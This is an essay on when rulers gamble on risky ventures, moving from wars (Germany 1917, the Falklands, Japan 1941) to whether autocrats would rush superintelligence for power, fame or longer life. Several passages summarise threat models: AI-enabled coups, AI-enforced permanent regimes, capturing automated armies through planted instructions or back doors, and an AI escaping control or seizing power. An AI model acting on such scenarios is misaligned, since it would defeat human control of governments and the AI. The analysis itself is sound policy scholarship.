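Britain's fleet took weeks to arrive. As Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen point out, this gave the junta almost a month to correct its mistake before the main fighting began on 1 May. By then it knew that Britain was willing to fight and had American support, yet it rejected at least four proposals that could have prevented a battle.

This decision looks much more like gambling for resurrection than the invasion does. The landing had turned protests into celebrations overnight, and Weisiger argues that the junta's legitimacy came to depend entirely on keeping the islands. The junta would probably fall if it withdrew, but it had some chance of success if it fought on. Downs and Rocke describe this position, in which a leader who has already started a conflict can't end it without risking removal from office. The invasion was probably a miscalculation,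 but it created the danger that made a real gamble attractive.

Even so, the Falklands case is an imperfect example of gambling for resurrection. Many officers and some of Britain's allies still thought that Britain could not retake islands 8,000 miles from home. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen also argue that the junta could have gained politically from a compromise. If that had failed, Anaya and Lami Dozo might have kept the regime in power by letting Galtieri take the blame. A threat to one member of a ruling group does not always threaten the others, so the members may disagree about whether to gamble.

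### How long can leaders keep such a war going?

Weisiger argues that leaders can start a war for private reasons but can't sustain intense fighting for long. They can continue only while people believe the war serves the country, and heavy losses make that hard to believe. After Argentine forces surrendered on the Falklands, Galtieri wanted to continue the war in some form. Argentina could still have harassed the British from the air, which worried officials in Washington. He called a crowd to the main square in Buenos Aires to build support, but it turned on the junta, and the police had to break up the rally. The armed forces also turned against the junta, and the war ended after about ten weeks.

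A leader can keep a small war going for longer than a large one. Weisiger's example is the war France fought in southern Turkey from 1919 to 1921 for a region of little value to it. A colonial lobby with fewer than 10,000 members had drawn France in and played down the resistance French troops met. Because the fighting was limited, the French public took little notice, and the war dragged on until France withdrew.

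This limit matters because, by Weisiger's count, only 10% of wars between states over the past two centuries were both intense and longer than a year, but those wars caused 86% of the deaths in battle. If he is right, leaders who fight only for their own benefit cause few of the worst wars.

Germany is an awkward case for this argument, because its leaders fought on for 22 months after January 1917 at enormous cost. Weisiger's reasoning may still apply, since it depends on what the public knows. Early in 1917 even Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat who favoured a compromise peace, thought Germany would keep its military superiority to the end, and the collapse in the autumn of 1918 surprised even people who had considered themselves pessimists. So public opinion can stop a leader's gamble only if people see it failing early enough to prevent some of the losses.

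### Japan, 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States was at least as reckless as Germany's submarine campaign. The American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's, and Japan was already stuck in a war in China that had begun in 1937. Its leaders knew how poor the odds were. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto told the prime minister that Japan would do well for six months to a year, but he had "no confidence" if the war lasted two or three years. Admiral Osami Nagano doubted that Japan could win at all.

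In Weisiger's account, Japan's leaders were driven by fear of national decline. In the summer of 1941 the United States stopped selling Japan oil, and it would resume only if Japan left China completely. Japan's leaders thought that conceding would invite further demands. In late October they agreed almost unanimously that accepting the American terms would eventually reduce Japan to a dependent, third-rate power. Japan's oil was running out, and the war in Europe was keeping several likely opponents busy, so waiting would reduce any chance of success. The leaders planned to seize the oil and other resources of South-East Asia quickly, and then negotiate a peace that kept the United States out of the region.

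Weisiger calls this a preventive war, which a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. As in gambling for resurrection, a poor chance of success may be better than certain decline. But the decline Japan's leaders expected was the country's rather than their own, and both those who wanted war and those who feared it argued about what would happen to the country. A promise that they could keep their jobs after leaving China would probably not have changed many minds.

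Goemans and Fey suggest that their mechanism may have been at work in Japan too, but they provide no evidence that Japanese leaders expected to lose power if they made concessions. The idea is plausible. The army would have had to explain to the public why it was abandoning a war in which so many people had died, and officers in that position may find it easy to believe that withdrawal would ruin the country. But one could attribute a private motive like this to leaders in almost any decision for war, so it needs separate evidence.

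Leaving China would have been far better for the Japanese people than the war that followed, which ended with two atomic bombs and a foreign occupation. Japan's leaders had this safer option but misjudged its value, so better information about American intentions might have prevented the war.

### Which cases pass the tests?

| | Expected to lose power otherwise | Knew the odds were poor | Had a safer option that was better for the country | Gave weight to their own survival |
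|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, January 1917 | Yes, as a ruling class | Knew the danger, but disagreed about the odds | Unclear, as Britain offered no acceptable peace | Probably |
| Argentina, decision to invade | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes, further negotiation | To some extent |
| Argentina, refusal to withdraw | Probably | Partly | Yes, a negotiated withdrawal | Probably |
| Japan, 1941 | Little evidence | Yes | Yes, but the leaders thought it was worse | Little evidence |

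None of these decisions clearly passes all four tests. Germany's comes close, and would be a convincing example if a tolerable peace had been available. The Argentine junta's refusal to withdraw probably illustrates a leader's interests diverging from the country's better than the invasion does, even though far more people write about the invasion. Japan's case shows that a government can knowingly accept terrible odds even when nothing threatens its leaders' jobs.

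We also can't use these cases to estimate how often leaders in danger gamble, because people study the cases for their disastrous results. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that they deliberately picked a decision that arguably changed history, and that one example can't replace a statistical test.

Leaders who consider a gamble and reject it get much less attention, and both Germany and Argentina provide examples. Germany's rulers gave up unrestricted submarine warfare in 1915 and again in 1916, although they already feared that a disappointing peace would bring reform or revolution. In 1978 the head of Argentina's navy proposed invading the Falklands, but the other two members of the junta voted it down. Anaya described that vote to a commission that existed only because there was a war in 1982 to investigate.

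## What could superintelligence give a ruler beyond what it gives the country?

A ruler would share some of the benefits of superintelligence with everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, with large gains in health and wealth. Citizens would benefit from this progress too, so only the ruler's private gains can explain why a ruler would take a risk that the country would refuse. These are a secure hold on power, a place in history and, for an old ruler, perhaps a longer life.

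### Ruling without supporters

Way and Weeks (2012) point out in *Making it Personal* that most dictators fall to regime insiders or their own security forces rather than to protesters. Protests set off Hosni Mubarak's fall in Egypt, but the army's decision not to shoot at the crowds ended his rule.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could end a dictator's dependence on such people. Surveillance systems could pick out dissenters from far more data than any secret police could read, so the ruler would need fewer informers. Software could collect taxes and check budgets in place of officials, who can strike or leak documents. Drones and robots built to follow orders could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. The ruler would then need fewer supporters to stay in power, or in the terms of selectorate theory, a smaller winning coalition.

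A smaller coalition is worth less to the ruler than one might expect, at least until it disappears altogether. Take the earlier example of a ruler with a budget of $1 billion and 1,000 supporters, and suppose AI takes over the work of most of them:

| People the ruler still needs | Yearly payment that keeps each one loyal | Total paid | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, replaceable from 1 million | $500,000 | $500 million | $500 million |
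| 100, replaceable from 1 million | $5 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 10, replaceable from 1 million | $50 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 10, replaceable only from 50 experts | $56 million | $556 million | $444 million |
| None | $0 | $0 | $1 billion |

A ruler gains a lot from needing fewer supporters only when the number falls to zero. Going from 1,000 supporters to 10 saves nothing, because a challenger can offer the same budget to the 10 who remain. It can even cost the ruler money. If only 50 people in the country know how to run the security systems, and any ruler needs 10 of them, a defector has a 20% chance of keeping a place under the next ruler instead of almost none, so the current ruler has to pay more for loyalty.

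The example leaves out some things that would help the ruler, such as how much easier it is to watch ten people than a thousand. But ten people can also plot together more easily, and Weeks's work on party regimes suggests that this ability matters a lot.

### How long could such a regime last?

Some dictatorships end because the dictator dies and the successor wants something else. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a regime might avoid this. The regime would write down the rules it wants to keep permanently, train an advanced AI to enforce them, and give that AI authority over the machines that do the work of the police and army. It would store copies of the AI in several places in case someone destroys one. Because the AI may change as it learns, the regime would also reload the original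 from time to time to check that newer versions still follow the rules. In the essay's hypothetical example, Stalin trains an AI to imitate him in the 1950s and then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

All of this assumes that the AI reliably does what the ruler intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If it did, it could protect the ruler from being overthrown. Goemans put the chance of irregular removal within five years at 21% for an autocrat who took power irregularly and stayed at peace. At a constant rate, the chance over twenty years would be about 61%, leaving aside other ways of losing office. About 80% of irregular removals led to exile, prison or death, so perfect security would spare such a ruler a nearly even chance of one of those fates. That estimate is probably too high for most established autocrats, who seem to get safer with time. Citizens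 would get almost none of this benefit and would lose any chance of replacing the ruler with a better one.

Elected leaders could want the same thing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. If a head of government replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader, he or she would no longer need anyone's help to stay in power illegally. In the past, many leaders must have failed at this, or never tried, because too few people would go along with it.

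An argument against racing to build superintelligence may not apply to a ruler even if it applies to the country. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a government in such a race risks war with its rivals, loss of control, and an extreme concentration of power at home. They conclude that states that put their own survival first should prefer a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. Like Fearon, they treat the state as a single actor. But a leader who expects to control the system may see the concentration of power as a reason to build it, and would then accept a greater risk of war and loss of control than the country should.

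### Have rulers backed technology to protect themselves before?

Nuclear weapons are probably the best precedent. For years, studies comparing democracies with autocracies found that regime type made little difference to whether a country tried to build the bomb. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that this comparison hid a large difference among autocracies. In their view, personalist rulers have more reason to want nuclear weapons than party leaders or juntas do, and fewer people around them who can object.

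Their explanation starts with the ruler's fear of the army. A personalist ruler with foreign enemies could build stronger conventional forces, but generals able to win a war may also be able to carry out a coup. Saddam Hussein limited communication even between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train together. A nuclear programme puts the new military power in the hands of scientists, who command no troops. Once it succeeds, it deters foreign governments from invading, and perhaps from undermining the regime covertly, since they would worry about who would get the warheads if the regime fell.

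The country pays for its ruler's nuclear weapons. An estimate from around 2011 put North Korea's yearly spending on them at $700 million, or nearly 2% of its GDP, and the programme had continued while many people starved. Weeks told On Wisconsin, a university alumni magazine, that such leaders don't feel the international consequences of a nuclear programme the way others do.

The 2012 draft of the article tests the argument on data from 1946 to 2009. For most of that period, Way and Weeks scored autocracies on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. They used two independent lists of the years in which each country pursued nuclear weapons. On one list, personalist regimes spent 7% of their years doing so, compared with 2.1% for all other regimes. On the other, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%. After adjusting for national wealth, military resources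 and the number of neighbouring countries, and excluding very small economies, they estimated that the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five or six times higher for personalist regimes.

These figures could mislead if personalist regimes were simply slower to build a bomb. A country that tries and fails for decades adds many more years of pursuit than one that succeeds quickly. On one of the lists, Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 without getting a bomb. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began. In their basic model, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as another regime to start one in a given year. This evidence is weaker because there were only 15 or 17 starts, depending on the list. In some versions of the test, a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

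The results fit the idea that rulers wanted the bomb to protect their regimes, but they don't isolate that motive. Personalist rulers may also be vainer than other autocrats, or freer to do what all autocrats would like to do. Personal background seems to matter too. Yukawa, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, found that leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons between 1945 and 2000. The bomb may not be a good bet for personalist rulers, because nuclear programmes tend to attract sanctions, and a study cited by Way and Weeks found that sanctions are more likely to destabilise personalist dictators than party or military rulers.

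Recent history has given rulers a personal reason to keep their nuclear programmes, whatever led them to start. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes lost their regimes and their lives within about a decade. Foreign governments may find it similarly hard to persuade a ruler to give up an AI project, because a promise not to overthrow the ruler afterwards is hard to believe.

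### Wanting the bomb and getting it

Rulers who want a technology for their own protection may be bad at developing it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that many nuclear projects fail because of how governments manage them. Rulers without a professional bureaucracy interfere in technical work and choose people for their loyalty, so the scientists become less productive or leave. Libya and Iraq fit this description. *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), by a scholar of both programmes, reports that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them.

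Personal rule doesn't always have this effect. Stalin dominated the Soviet state as completely as any of these rulers did theirs, but he had a large and capable bureaucracy. Spies helped the Soviet Union test its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Way and Weeks use this example to distinguish personalism from the patronage-based rule that Hymans blames for slow projects.

If AI works the same way, the rulers with the strongest private motive will often be unable to build superintelligence themselves, and the cases to worry about are personal rulers of states with strong institutions or strong technology companies. But software spreads more easily than warheads, so a ruler who can't build a system might be able to buy or steal one. Bad management is especially dangerous with a technology that could escape control, because engineers who are afraid to tell a ruler that the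 project is late will probably be even more afraid to say that the system has stopped following instructions.

### What unrest does to AI purchases in China

Some governments already buy AI for political control. To study facial recognition in China, Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched news reports of protests, demands and threats in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 (*AI-tocracy*, 2023). About 28,000 of the contracts were between facial-recognition firms and police or other public security bodies. One, from 2018, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

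Local security agencies bought more facial recognition after a quarter with more unrest. A one standard deviation increase in unrest, or about 18 extra events in a quarter, led to roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. The agencies also bought more surveillance cameras.

Unrest and purchases could both rise for some other reason, such as rapid economic growth, so Beraja and colleagues used weather to predict when unrest would occur. A storm may keep people off the streets, but it shouldn't otherwise lead the police to order software three months later. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but the figure depends partly on how the data are randomly split. Across 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simple comparison. Weather alone also predicted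 unrest poorly. The prediction combines local weather with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, so it may partly pick out places that tend to join national waves of protest.

It is harder to find out whether facial recognition reduces unrest, because the places that buy it are the ones that expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues found that weather that usually brings unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. The effect shrank by about a quarter for each standard deviation of accumulated purchases, although the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard in two of the four versions of the analysis. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference.

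A year after buying the systems, police departments were also hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is the closest the study comes to showing that AI shrinks the winning coalition, but it doesn't show this, because patrol officers in a provincial city can't remove a national leader and the software didn't replace the people who could. The buyers were also local officials, so their purchases are little evidence of how much risk China's leaders would accept. Beraja and colleagues say that AI isn't yet the main source of China's political stability.

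Their findings on the firms may matter more for superintelligence. Firms that won a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products within two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of the new products were for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. A regime that buys AI for its own protection can therefore speed up AI development generally, even if nobody intended it to.

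Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six such systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, including a Chinese policing platform, Russia's Sfera and facial-recognition vans in Britain. Contrary to their expectations, they found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. These features included police use of data that citizens had given the government for other purposes, and human checks that users ignored. They also found that systems run by military and security institutions often escape formal oversight. An elected leader who wanted to depend on fewer people might therefore find some of the tools already in place. The study compared documents about each system, so it doesn't show whether the systems made any leader safer.

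### A place in history

A leader might also accept a risk to the country in order to become famous. Whoever governs the first country to build superintelligence could expect to be remembered for generations, if the project succeeds and humanity survives.

Way and Weeks suggest that a motive like this played a part in several nuclear programmes. Drawing on psychological profiles, they write that personalist rulers are often intense narcissists who treat the state's achievements as proof of their own greatness. Muammar Gaddafi gathered more than 200 African kings and tribal rulers in 2008 to promote a single African government, which he presumably meant to lead. North Korea's government claims that a double rainbow and a new star marked the birth of Kim Jong Il, whose rise to power roughly coincided with the start of the country's nuclear weapons programme.

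This is weak evidence that vanity caused the programmes. Such profiles rely on diagnosis from a distance, and mostly cover leaders who were already notorious. We would also need to know about equally vain rulers who spent their money on something else. And prestige doesn't always benefit only the leader. Nuclear weapons have been popular with the public in Pakistan, India and France, so a leader who wants them for the country's standing may be giving citizens what they want.

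The clearest evidence would come from leaders whose decisions could no longer affect their hold on office. In the late 1980s, during a deep economic crisis, President Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast built one of the largest churches in the world in his home town. He was in his eighties and had ruled since independence, and it is hard to see how the church helped him stay in power. Even this case has other explanations, since he was a devout Catholic and said he paid for the church himself.

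There are more final-term presidents to study, but they differ from other presidents in several ways at once. They no longer need to please voters, so they may pursue an unpopular policy out of conviction, and observers can't tell whether a president sincerely believes history will approve of the policy or chose it to win that approval. Their memoirs don't help much, because presidents write them partly to be remembered well. A concern for legacy can also make leaders more cautious, or lead them to sign a peace agreement. It is therefore hard to say how much risk the motive adds on average, and it may add almost none.

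A leader's desire for fame would probably have its greatest effect on when they choose to build superintelligence. Suppose that building it now has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, while ten more years of safety research would cut this to 5%. The country would most likely still get the technology if it waited, so it should wait unless getting the benefits ten years earlier is worth an extra 15 percentage points of risk. But a leader with only a 30% chance of still being in power in ten years would probably lose the credit to someone else by waiting. That leader has an 80% chance of becoming famous by building it now and less than a 29% chance by waiting.

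A leader who wants to be remembered also needs people to survive. A general may become a legend even after losing a great battle, but if a leader's AI killed everyone, no one would be left to remember that leader. This might make a leader who cares about fame more cautious about AI than about war.

### Why an autocrat might fear AI more than the public does

The argument from regime survival assumes that the ruler will control the AI. Way and Weeks's reasoning about nuclear weapons suggests otherwise. The bomb appealed to rulers because scientists couldn't easily use it against them, whereas an engineer with hidden access to the robots that guard the palace could take over the country within hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to capture an automated army, including secret instructions planted by insiders, back doors left by the manufacturer, and hacking by a foreign power. They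 add that a company at the technological frontier might build a new force. A ruler who fears a coup enough to stop generals from talking to each other has good reason to keep such systems out of the country.

AI could also provoke the unrest that the ruler wants it to suppress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if machines replace most labour, income will go mainly to owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it. If AI made the economy grow very fast, the ruler could afford to redistribute a lot. But people may lose their jobs several years before machines can replace the riot police, and in the meantime the regime would still depend on human police and soldiers to control angry crowds.

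The AI might escape everyone's control, including the ruler's. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies, because governments that build autonomous AI into their basic functions come to rely on processes they can't control. It compares them to an autocrat who can't stop polluted air from blowing across the border. The argument is about the limits of law and state power, and the paper doesn't show that an autocracy has lost control of an AI system this way, but it is a useful reply to the idea that a strong enough state could order its AI to behave.

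Removing people from the chain of command may make the danger worse. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI has goals of its own, it could then take power for itself. A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials to guard against betrayal also removes the people who could switch off an AI that turned against the ruler.

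An AI could take control of the government but leave citizens alive and reasonably prosperous. That might be a mixed result for the citizens, and some people living under a brutal regime would probably welcome it. It would be a complete loss for the ruler, who therefore has more to fear from this kind of loss of control than the public does.

These dangers matter most to rulers who are already secure. A ruler with a 99.9% chance of staying in power has almost nothing to gain from a perfectly loyal robot army, and would be foolish to accept even a 2% risk of losing everything to get one. A ruler who expects a coup within the year has much more to gain, and might reasonably take that risk.

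Even an insecure ruler may not need superintelligence. The facial recognition that Chinese police bought before 2020 was primitive by today's standards, yet it seems to have reduced unrest. AI systems much less capable than superintelligence, and therefore easier to control, might provide most of the security a ruler wants through better surveillance and obedient drones. The case for gambling on superintelligence then depends on how much safety it would add, which could be small as long as the threats are all domestic.

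Foreign threats are harder to deal with in this way. The case for a race that Katzke and Futerman examine assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over all others. Cameras and drones at home would not protect a ruler against that. A ruler who believed a hostile state was about to build it first would feel in danger even with loyal guards, and could have as much reason to gamble as one who expected a coup.

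## How much risk would a longer life justify for an ageing ruler?

An old ruler might also hope that superintelligence would speed up medical research enough to slow or reverse ageing. Two of the world's most powerful rulers are in their seventies and have talked about people living to 150, though they didn't link this to AI.

### What Putin and Xi said

On 3 September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up a conversation between Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72. Meduza's *Hot mic catches Putin and Xi discussing immortality and organ transplants* reports it as their interpreters relayed it. Xi said that few people used to reach 70, but that someone of that age today is "still a child". Putin answered that biotechnology would let people keep replacing their organs, grow younger and "even achieve immortality". Xi added that people might live to 150 this century.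 The exchange lasted less than a minute and ended with Xi laughing, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

Xi may have been making small talk, but Putin's interest goes further. In 2024 he announced a national programme called New Health Preservation Technologies. The News' *Inside Putin’s $26bn quest for longevity* (2026) describes work on a gene therapy to slow cell ageing, printing living tissue, and growing human organs inside mini-pigs. Russian scientists say they have printed human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland, and they aim to replace human organs by 2030. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that a research institute run by Putin's close friend Mikhail Kovalchuk keeps more than 7,000 monkeys and has helped set up a bank of blood from long-lived primates. A source close to the Kremlin attributed the programme to "an obsession amplified by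 lobbying".

The $26 billion probably overstates what Russia spends on ageing, because the programme also covers ordinary disease prevention. Its official goal is to save 175,000 lives by 2030. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock*, experts doubted that the programme could reach its goals and thought much of the science dubious.

This is good evidence that Putin wants people to live longer, and perhaps that he wants to himself, but it has almost no bearing on AI. Neither man mentioned AI in Beijing, or any risk he would take for a longer life. Putin did connect AI with longevity at an AI conference in 2022, where he said it would help raise Russia's average life expectancy above 80 (BSS, *Russia strives for life expectancy of over 80 years, says Putin*, 2022), but he was talking about a national target and ordinary AI tools. In November 2025 he told another AI conference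 that people might reach 150 but would never find it enough, "just like money" (Charter 97, *Putin Again Talked About Living To 150 Years Of Age*, 2025).

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die of something, so a person who wants to live as long as possible should weigh the danger of the operation against the danger of going without it. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

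His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have *L*<sub>0</sub> years left on average without superintelligence and *L*<sub>1</sub> years if the launch succeeds. If it fails, which happens with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. A launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × *L*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *L*<sub>0</sub>, or

*x* < 1 − *L*<sub>0</sub>/*L*<sub>1</sub>.

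The right-hand side is the highest acceptable risk, the largest probability of catastrophe at which someone still prefers the gamble to the status quo. Here that person cares only about years of life.

Bostrom sets *L*<sub>0</sub> at 40 remaining years of life, roughly the average for people alive today. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk would then be 97%, compared with 33% if people gained only 20 years.

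A ruler in their mid-seventies has fewer years to lose than a younger one. The table assumes 12, though the number could be higher or lower depending on health and medical care.

| What a successful launch brings | Highest acceptable risk with 40 years left | Highest acceptable risk with 12 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97% | 99% |
| 20 extra years | 33% | 62.5% |
| Half as many years again | 33% | 33% |
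| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 73% |

When the prize is 1,400 years of life, the ruler and the citizen would both accept almost any risk. Their ages hardly matter, because 12 and 40 remaining years are both tiny by comparison.

If both gained 20 years, the ruler's limit would be nearly twice the citizen's. However, Bostrom suggests that the gain might be this small because ageing itself remained untreated, in which case a 74-year-old would probably gain less than a 34-year-old. If success lengthened everyone's remaining life by half, the ruler would gain six years and the citizen 20, and their limits would be the same.

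The last row seems more realistic, since few people care as much about the year 3000 as about next year. At a discount rate of 3%, 1,400 years count as about 33 years, 40 years as 18, and 12 years as 9. The ruler's limit is then well above the citizen's.

But the table assumes that superintelligence would make life longer but no better. Bostrom points out that people who are poor or miserable have more to gain from it than those who live well. If success also made the citizen's life twice as good, the citizen's limit in the last row would rise from 44% to 72%, almost exactly the limit for a ruler who already lives in comfort and would gain only time.

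### Why an old ruler would hurry

A government could probably wait while researchers make the system safer, rather than having to choose between deploying it now and never deploying it. An old person has more to lose by waiting than a young one.

Suppose that a launch today has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that every five years of research cuts that risk by two thirds. The table shows each person's chance of living to see a successful launch, and all its numbers are illustrative. In two rows, as in Bostrom, a person's chance of dying is the same every year until the launch. In the other two, it grows by about 10% with each year of age, which is closer to real adult mortality.

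| | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that the launch kills everyone | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Citizen with 40 years left, constant death rate | 70% | 79% | 75% |
| Ruler with 12 years left, constant death rate | 70% | 59% | 42% |
| Citizen with 40 years left, rising death rate | 70% | 89% | 95% |
| Ruler with 12 years left, rising death rate | 70% | 73% | 56% |

Assuming a constant death rate exaggerates the conflict between the ruler and the citizen. Under that assumption, a five-year delay helps the citizen and hurts the ruler, who has only a 66% chance of surviving it. A real 74-year-old with a life expectancy of 12 more years has about an 81% chance, because death is more likely at 85 than at 75. The ruler then gains slightly from a five-year delay, though much less than the citizen does, and they disagree only about longer delays.

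Bostrom also gives a formula for the delay that maximises life expectancy:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

Here *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it (0.22 a year in this example), and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. By the formula, the citizen does best to wait five years and launch at a risk of 10%, and the ruler to wait five months and launch at 27%. With rising death rates, the citizen does best to wait about 13 years and launch at about 2%, and the ruler to wait about three years and launch at about 16%. The ruler's preferred launch is riskier on either assumption, but how much riskier depends heavily on how one models death.

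Small changes in the ruler's health also matter. The ruler loses by waiting five years if their chance of surviving that long is below 78%, which is about the chance for someone with a life expectancy of 11 more years instead of 12. Political risk can also cancel the ruler's gain from waiting. On Goemans's figures, an autocrat who took power irregularly has a large enough risk even at peace, with roughly a 4% chance of dying within five years during or soon after an irregular removal.

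The conflict could be milder if safety improves quickly once a superintelligent system exists. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after that point, before anyone puts the system to wide use, because researchers can then test the real thing. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause at that stage for a few months to a few years. Even a ruler with 12 years left could accept a pause of a few months, but would have much more reason than a young citizen to resist extending it.

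### Why the rich might gamble for years but not for money

The economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. At 1% a year, for example, the cumulative risk would reach about 10% after ten years and 26% after thirty.

In Bostrom's summary, Jones finds that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Someone who already has plenty gains little from having more, so they have little reason to risk their life for it. But if AI also lowers death rates, the total risk worth taking becomes much larger. Earlier work by Hall and Jones on health spending helps explain why. As societies grow richer, each extra purchase matters less, while an extra year of life keeps its value.

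Jones's model has a planner who acts for everybody, so it does not compare rulers with citizens. Still, an autocrat is about as rich as anyone can be, so faster growth would barely improve their daily life. That should make them more cautious than a poor citizen about a gamble that only brings wealth. But extra years of life are one of the few things they can't already buy. A ruler who came to believe that superintelligence could provide them might therefore go from being among the least willing to gamble to being among the most willing.

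### Citizens would live longer too

If everyone can have a treatment for ageing, citizens benefit from it as well as the ruler. The citizen's limits above are high because they include the citizen's own extra years, and a 74-year-old pensioner has as much reason to hurry as a 74-year-old ruler. On this model, the main conflict is between old and young, and some older voters might support a leader who wanted to rush.

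The conflict between ruler and nation is much sharper if the ruler reserves the treatment for a few people. Citizens who will never receive it have no reason to accept any risk for it, while the ruler's limit stays at 99%. Selectorate theory suggests why a ruler might do this. Supporters who would lose the treatment if the ruler fell would have an unusually strong reason to stay loyal, and cash can't easily match decades of extra life. But the public would probably be furious if it found out, and a ruler who still depended on human soldiers would have to consider that.

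### Caring about children and country

Few people care only about their own survival. Bostrom accepts that someone with a beloved grandchild may want to wait longer than their own prospects would justify. He adds that young people may likewise want to hurry for the sake of parents and grandparents they love, so the two effects might roughly cancel out across the population.

An old ruler's parents are probably dead, so concern for them is unlikely to offset concern for the ruler's children, who have longer to live. If death rates rise with age, a ten-year delay lowers the ruler's chance of seeing a successful launch by 14 percentage points and raises the chance for a child with 40 years left by 25 points. A ruler who cares about that child's survival a little more than half as much as their own should prefer waiting ten years to launching now. This is a strong argument against the idea that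 an old ruler would gamble, at least for rulers who have children and care about them.

Concern for the country should have the same effect, because a ruler who gave real weight to citizens' lives would choose a launch date closer to the one that suits citizens. It is less clear how much weight rulers give those lives. According to The News, critics of Putin's programme noted that the 175,000 lives it promised to save roughly matched independent estimates of Russian troop losses in Ukraine.

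### Could other medicine get there first?

A ruler has less reason to gamble on superintelligence if ordinary research can deliver a longer life. In Bostrom's example, it might make sense to delay launching superintelligence for 50 years if people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. If Putin believes in Russia's longevity programme, it should make him more patient about AI.

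Progress in extending life so far gives a 74-year-old little reason to hope for a much longer one. TRT Balkan's *Xi, Putin, and the 150-year lifespan* cites a 2024 study in which life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by only 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019. Replacing organs is unlikely to be enough, because ageing affects the whole body, as Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out.

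Putin's daughter Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist, is more hopeful. In The Moscow Times' *Putin’s Daughter Says Fear of Death Will Drive Advances Against Aging* (2026), she predicts that medicine will tackle ageing within 10 to 20 years, although she concedes scientists have made limited progress in extending life beyond a natural span of 85 to 90. Even if she is right, her father may not live long enough to benefit. Someone with a remaining life expectancy of 12 years has about a 58% chance of living another ten years and a 14% chance of living another twenty.

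AI less capable than superintelligence might shorten the wait. Bostrom doubts that it would quickly reduce death rates across the population, since new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach billions of people. A ruler needs only enough for one person and can skip the trials. According to an investigation described by Novaya Gazeta Europe, Putin has bathed in deer antler extract, a scientifically unproven rejuvenation treatment. For someone that willing to experiment, a promising drug from a specialised AI could remove much of the reason to gamble on anything more dangerous.

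### Trades that most people would refuse

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that hardly anyone thinks about survival the way Bostrom's model assumes. He writes that if you asked an average person what risk of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. He also objects that the model leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

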